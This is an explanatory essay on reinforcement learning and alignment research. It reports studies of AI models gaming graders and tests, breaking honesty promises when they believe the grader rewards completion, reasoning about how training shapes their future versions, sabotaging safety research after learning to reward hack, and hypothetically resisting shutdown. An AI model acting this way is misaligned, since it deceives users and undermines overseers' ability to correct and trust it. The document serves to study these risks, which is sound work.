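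In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that most of a language model's competence still comes from imitating people. Byrnes guesses that a model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after training with verifiable rewards. On these invented numbers, if we count each doubling of the probability as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits, or 95% of the total, and later training supplies about 8. The later training still turns a model that nearly always fails into one worth using. Byrnes adds that the balance could change if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which they have since done.

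The 2025 result is therefore good evidence about the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined, but weak evidence about today's frontier models. Those runs trained models of up to 32 billion weights, mostly on self-contained problems. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger runs and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Lambert says current training covers about a million environments. The test is also harder to repeat now because developers teach models to reason before reinforcement learning begins. Lambert doubts that a true base model still exists for comparison.

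### Why reward need not become the goal

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would interfere with its reward, but they assume that the agent plans to get reward. Alex Turner disputed this assumption for trained networks in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI compares possible futures by the reward they contain. But in the update formula above, the reward only scales each change in the weights, so the network need not represent it.

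Each time the robot whose reward comes from a ceiling camera drives towards dust and gets a reward, training strengthens whatever computation led it there. This may produce a robot that heads for dust. Covering the lens would bring more reward, but if the robot never does this in training, no update strengthens the tendency to do it. A robot that valued clean floors and could foresee the effects of training might even avoid covering the lens, because the reward for doing so would change its values.

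Experiments confirm that a network can learn to pursue something other than its reward. In a 2022 experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The training data had not distinguished between reaching the coin and running to the right, so the network's inductive bias determined which goal it learned.

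Turner's argument shows that training does not automatically make reward the goal, but it doesn't rule this out. A language model's pretraining text covers graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so the model can learn about them before its own reinforcement learning starts. If it predicts what a grader will check, and this raises its score, the same formula strengthens the habit. Since this habit is useful for many tasks, it may get more reinforcement than a habit that suits only one. Byrnes expects training with verifiable rewards to favour success by any available means, and so to erode the decent behaviour that a model learns from human text, though how often this happens has to be measured.

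### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

When the grader rewards what users want, ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that does what users want from one that does what the grader rewards. Passing more of these tests isn't evidence for one possibility over the other, just as a Bayesian agent can't test its prior belief that an action leads to disaster if it never tries that action.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Their method has four steps:

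1. Generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about an invented world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbs the claims as background knowledge.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two authorities' preferences are swapped.
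4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

The preferences mostly concerned code style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The researchers had first tried documents about one authority at a time, but models then inferred that the other authorities agreed with it. Stating the preferences in the prompt might have led a capable model to recognise the test and act accordingly.

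Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

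They then examined checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from a single run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or leadership. The balance changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document.

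In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
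| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed a lot when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

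These results weaken the reassuring reading of Turner's argument, in which trained networks learn various habits but pay no attention to reward. They don't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one authority. The released version of o3 had also gone through safety training.

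Newer models seem to have the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it score well.

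A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes models that could recognise a safety test yet conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones. By the end of capabilities training, the models' reasoning about tests had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. AIXI would also act on its best guess about the source of its reward, but its definition specifies how it forms that guess.

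### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Measuring a trait's rise in one training run doesn't explain why it spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test explanations that they have so far mostly argued about in words. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training set-ups.

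The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a strategy initially appears in 1% of attempts, and its odds rise by 1% at each training step where it helps. A strategy that helps in every environment reaches 99.5% after 1,000 steps, however many environments there are. A trick that works in only one environment also reaches 99.5% if all 1,000 steps take place there. If the steps are split evenly among ten environments, the trick helps at only 100 steps and reaches 2.7%. With a hundred environments, it helps at only 10 steps and reaches 1.1%.

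The usual remedy for a network that has learned the wrong rule is to vary its training environments. If designers put the coin in many different places, the network can no longer rely on running to the right. This remedy may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score well in every new environment. Varied training also favours understanding what the user wants. The two strategies earn the same reward when the grader is accurate, but when the grader makes mistakes, the model that follows the grader scores higher.

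Developers are already making training environments more varied. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on a larger and more diverse set than it used for the model's predecessor, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later versions. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

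That behaviour is closer to Turner's picture of an agent that foresees how training would change it than to simple reward-seeking, because a model that cared only about its present score would have no reason to consider its successors. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Apollo's finding doesn't show that varied training caused the behaviour, since Z.ai changed other things as well. GLM-5.3 may not be unusual, because the forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* describes evidence that models sometimes act with later checkpoints in mind, and in some cases call them future versions of themselves.

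### From cheating on tasks to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking on programming tests can lead a model to misbehave well beyond those tests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment showing this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model general information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments with known loopholes, which it learned to exploit.

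At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to those environments. It became more willing to cooperate with malicious people and more likely to deceive. In one test, it tried to undermine safety research in about 12% of attempts. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

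One remedy, called inoculation prompting, changed the training instructions to present the cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in almost every attempt, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the sort of system that breaks rules. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on which computation it strengthens, not only on which action earned it. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

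Developers can also use an automated monitor to detect and penalise cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues, including Turner, point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. In their method, attempts that the monitor flags change only a designated set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. Deleting them can also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. So far the team has tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

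Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios requiring traits such as truthfulness improved results on several other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with 100 training steps on one open model, gpt-oss-20b. Their results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. A model that had become better at recognising what alignment tests reward would also score higher on them, so the evidence for good traits needs the same kind of contrastive test as the evidence for reward-seeking.

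### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Developers have to decide whether to use a model even though they can't prove how it will behave. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the models it had in July 2026 are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The claim about undetected misalignment is based partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes, or relevant capabilities or tendencies changing suddenly as models grow.

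Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

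A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whether it follows its users, its grader or some goal of its own. But this argument from limited capabilities applies only to the models that METR considered, and each gain in capability weakens it. The theorem about the Golden Handcuffs agent, by contrast, would hold for an agent of any ability that met its conditions, but nobody has built such an agent.

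More observation can't fully replace the missing proof. As with SafeOpt's test flights, a run of successes only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. After 10,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failures a day if the model does a million tasks daily. The limit also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which is doubtful for a model that acts on its beliefs about graders. Interventions such as Højmark and colleagues' give evidence about how a model would act under different beliefs, but only for the beliefs and tasks that researchers think to try.

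Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. After a series of incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

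Limited capabilities may soon stop being a reason for confidence. METR had much greater access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk of AI speeding up its own development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

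## Expert judgement on the routes to general intelligence

The theorems and experiments in earlier sections don't settle which approach, if any, leads to general intelligence. Researchers and investors still have to decide what to work on and what to fund. Their judgements deserve about as much weight as the reasons behind them. Many of the people quoted below also have a career or a company that depends on their being right.

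### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the most ambitious claim for reinforcement learning in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that every ability we associate with intelligence, from perception to language, can be explained as a means of getting more reward. Suppose an agent gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company. In a complex enough world, maximising even a simple reward can therefore require many abilities, and a different reward would require much the same ones.

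*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes this claim from the reward hypothesis (discussed in the section on AIXI), which concerns the goals a reward can express. The claim is also stronger than saying that designers could write a separate reward for each ability, because Silver and colleagues expect the abilities to appear without anyone rewarding them directly. Their main example is AlphaZero, whose only reward in Go was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, and the same method worked for chess.

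The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that a good reward maximiser would have the abilities associated with intelligence. AIXI is a reward maximiser that can be defined but not computed. Silver and colleagues further conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire these abilities, and this is the claim that matters for building one. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle can't learn to run from lions by trial and error.

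In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything and that its supporters only show that known abilities are consistent with it. This is a fair criticism of the paper's squirrel and robot examples, since almost any useful ability helps to earn some reward, but it is less fair to the hypothesis itself, which would be false if agents in rich environments stayed incompetent. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides, calls the paper a thought experiment and suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. According to the slides, most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough to test the hypothesis.

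Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every goal to one number. Suppose a kitchen robot can follow three routines. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. A family that wants some of both would choose the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the third routine gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5, whatever the weights, so a robot that maximizes reward would never choose the third.

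A designer could avoid this with a single reward equal to the lower of the two scores, but that works only if the designer knows the family's priorities in advance. If those priorities change, an agent that learns about cleanliness and quiet separately can adapt almost at once, while an agent that has seen only the combined score has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues add that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it a bad approach. *Reward is not enough* (2022) similarly concludes that reward maximisation is insufficient both for studying intelligence and for creating safe agents.

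### Learning from experience instead of people

Four years later, Silver and Sutton made a more practical argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that a system that learns from human judges can't discover strategies those judges fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as an examiner's mark for a language student rather than an expert's opinion of the lesson plan. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

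Developers have since moved a long way in this direction. By the estimates in the previous section, post-training now uses more computing at Anthropic and OpenAI than pretraining does. But frontier models still learn from human text first, so their progress supports adding experience to human data but doesn't show that an agent could learn without that data.

Sutton would go much further. His Oak architecture, whose name stands for options and knowledge, describes an agent that starts without specific knowledge of its world, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. The abstract of his talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, lists three special features. Every part of the agent keeps learning. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also adjusts. And the agent builds its own abstractions in five steps, which a robot vacuum cleaner might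 go through like this:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "I am in a doorway".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a routine for getting to a doorway from wherever it is.
4. It learns a model of where the routine ends and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with whole routines instead of single turns of the wheels.

In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The founders reason from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data, and a long-term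 goal of building an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

The big world hypothesis is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind universal priors. Solomonoff's predictor has the true source among its hypotheses from the start and converges on it, whereas Sutton's agent never does and must keep correcting its approximations. Sutton's assumption is more realistic for any computer, but most of the guarantees in this field depend on the true source being among the hypotheses. Safety testing also becomes harder, because an agent that keeps learning after release may stop behaving like the version that passed the tests.

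Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though this is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, "totally curable". Oak Lab can test this technical claim, and success at large scale would be much better evidence for the programme than its founder's reputation.

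Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company was valued at $5.1 billion in April 2026, when it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's investor, also backed it to support systems that go beyond human knowledge. By September the company had added six "cofounders" and still planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

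The valuation is weak evidence about whether the approach will work. An investor who thought success would be worth a trillion dollars could justify the price while putting the chance of success at about 0.5%.

### Could anyone control such an agent?

Silver and Sutton propose steering their agents with a reward that a neural network computes from the user's words and sensor data. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback from the user would correct the reward function over time. For instance, an agent making paperclips would get a new reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret. They also expect physical experiments to slow self-improvement, though this constraint is weak in mathematics and programming,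 where an agent can gain experience as fast as its computers run.

Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with David Silver and Richard Sutton that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks their plan for aligning those agents would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he starts with their example of an agent rewarded for improving a user's fitness. The agent could raise its reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

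Many agents plan with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, so a better reward function would not be enough to control them. The estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. Learned values can also lead people to refuse an addictive drug that would be rewarding, and some addicts take medicine that blocks the reward. We approve of this in people, but an artificial agent may similarly work against the reward signal that its designer meant to control it with.

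Engineers today handle such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and then fail suddenly, once an agent can predict the correction and plan to avoid it. Silver and Sutton's user feedback is a version of the same process. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will detect bad goals while they can still correct them. The previous section has evidence on both sides. Researchers caught models cheating and reduced the damage, but they also found models whose honesty depended on what the models predicted a grader would prefer.

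Byrnes worries less about whether language models will be nice, because they pick up niceness by imitating people. An agent trained from scratch on rewards would see someone queuing for ice cream and learn that queuing leads to ice cream, without acquiring any wish to respect the queue. *Foom & Doom 2* adds that using AIs to help supervise other AIs is unlikely to solve the problem for agents trained this way. These arguments apply most directly to agents like Oak and less to frontier models, though Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to erode what frontier models pick up from human text.

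Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues made a related argument about testing in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). Testing a capable agent that plans far ahead to maximise reward is dangerous if the test gives it a real opportunity to escape human control. Without such an opportunity, the agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe, because an agent that recognised the test would have reason to behave well. They concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

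That dilemma is strongest for an agent that already pursues long-term reward and can tell when it is being tested. Tests on weaker systems and experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can still be informative. But neither can guarantee how a more capable successor will behave, so the argument is a good reason to distrust a safety case that consists only of passed tests.

### Theory first

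Vanessa Kosoy wants to state precisely what a safe system should achieve, then look for learning algorithms that provably come close to it. The proof would establish a regret bound, a limit on how far the learner falls short of the best possible score. If seizing its own off-switch would greatly lower an agent's score, then an agent with low regret doesn't seize it, and nobody has to analyse that danger separately. Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* describes her programme and includes her replies to his doubts.

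One of her criteria, the Hippocratic principle, requires that an AI not make things worse than the user would without it, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs. In her proposed algorithm, the AI learns what the user tends to do, draws a few plans at random from that model, and carries out the one it expects to turn out best. Suppose the user's own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of disaster in the next hour. If the AI draws five plans, the chance that any of them is disastrous is at most about 5%, so that is the limit on the risk even if the AI always mistakes a disastrous plan for the best one. The AI acts only if the likely gain outweighs the extra risk, and otherwise leaves the user in charge. With 100 plans, the limit would rise to 63%, so the method's safety depends on limiting how hard the AI optimises.

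Kosoy also works on the problem that no learner's hypotheses can describe the whole world. With Alex Appel, she developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" is then the set of all distributions in which the odd bits are always 0, with any probabilities for the even bits. A learner can use that regularity without explaining the rest of the data.

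Byrnes doubts that learners simple enough for proofs of low regret will reach human level. To help a microscope designer, an AI might have to notice a link between lenses and an obscure branch of geometry, decide to study it, and work through examples. It would choose its thoughts by their results, as a player chooses moves in a game. Byrnes thinks that such a system would by default also discover that staying switched on helps it to learn. Any proof of low regret would then have to address that danger explicitly, which Kosoy's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

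Kosoy replies that her claims are about criteria and leave the choice of algorithm open, and that she is trying to formalise just this kind of deliberate thinking. She compares the programme to cryptography, where a proof can cover all possible attacks without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. She also claims that deep reinforcement learning already satisfies some bound of this kind, although nobody yet knows the right prior or the rate.

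Without those, the bound can't certify any particular system. The Golden Handcuffs theorems show how weak a bound can be even when someone has worked it out. Kosoy's criteria also cover only a system's intended outputs. To stop it from acting through, say, a flaw in the operating system, she suggests running it in encrypted form, which would be extremely slow. But Byrnes hasn't proved that his obstacle is unavoidable. He rates his confidence as low and thinks Kosoy should continue her work.

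### Is AIXI a useful picture of modern systems?

Cole Wyeth defends a different use of theory in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026). AIXI combines a learned predictive model, whose inner workings nobody designs, with a reward signal. Wyeth argues that this has turned out to describe pretraining followed by reinforcement learning fairly accurately. It also suggests which kinds of control are worth asking engineers for, such as exposing a model's predictions, making an agent care only about the near future, or making it pessimistic in unfamiliar situations. He considers it much less realistic to hope to extract a neat, distinct representation of "human values" from a network.

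Wyeth admits that his career gives him a reason to think well of AIXI. He also notes that reinforcement learning, unlike AIXI, trains behaviour without exposing a separate planning step, so AIXI may give the impression that engineers have more access to a model's workings than they do.

A commenter raised the more serious objection that AIXI has its goal by definition, so the theory doesn't address how training gives a network its goals. Wyeth answers that AIXI can at least go wrong in a similar way, if its prior favours a false account of where rewards come from. He also expects training across a very wide range of tasks to push capable networks towards pursuing reward. He asks why a change of year, for instance, would flip a network's goal without also disrupting its abilities.

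The same abilities may serve many goals, so an agent that stopped caring about reward could still write excellent code, and it might keep earning reward as long as that served its goals. Wyeth lists ways this could happen and says he is still confused about some of them. Experiments on o3 give him some support, because later checkpoints followed the grader more, but the experiments can't show what the model ultimately values. AIXI is therefore a reasonable model of one possible outcome of training, and researchers can use it as a baseline for measuring how far real systems differ.

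### Staying with neural networks

Most developers have chosen to improve the systems they have. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that frontier AI will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. If so, safety methods tested on today's models have a good chance of remaining relevant, and developers can add them to existing training, which is a large practical advantage. If a design like Oak overtook language models, much of that work might not transfer.

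The company's researchers don't rule out such a change. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four pathways from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, alongside larger models, better coordination between agents and self-improving AI. This is compatible with the 2025 assumption, which concerns a nearer future. But the pathways could combine, since AI that does research might find a new paradigm sooner than a safety plan allows for.

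In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found only two on designs meant to be safer from the start. A count of papers misses unpublished work and doesn't measure quality. But it suggests that few people at these companies were looking for safer alternatives, and so that the lack of a working one is weak evidence that none is possible. Work on alternatives like Scientist AI comes mainly from elsewhere.

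Surveys give a broader sample of opinion but become outdated quickly. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. In early 2025, "current approaches" meant systems with far less reinforcement learning than today's. The results also don't show which alternative the respondents preferred, so they aren't evidence for Oak, AIXI or any other particular approach.

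Kernel methods and Gaussian processes have no comparable advocate in these debates, and none of the programmes described here involves scaling them up to reach general intelligence. Their defenders make narrower claims, which the evidence in earlier sections supports. They say these methods work well on tabular data, quantify uncertainty when measurements are scarce, support safety proofs for machines with a few settings, and help theorists understand neural networks. The kernel researchers who have come closest to frontier AI use their methods as tools to read and steer language models.
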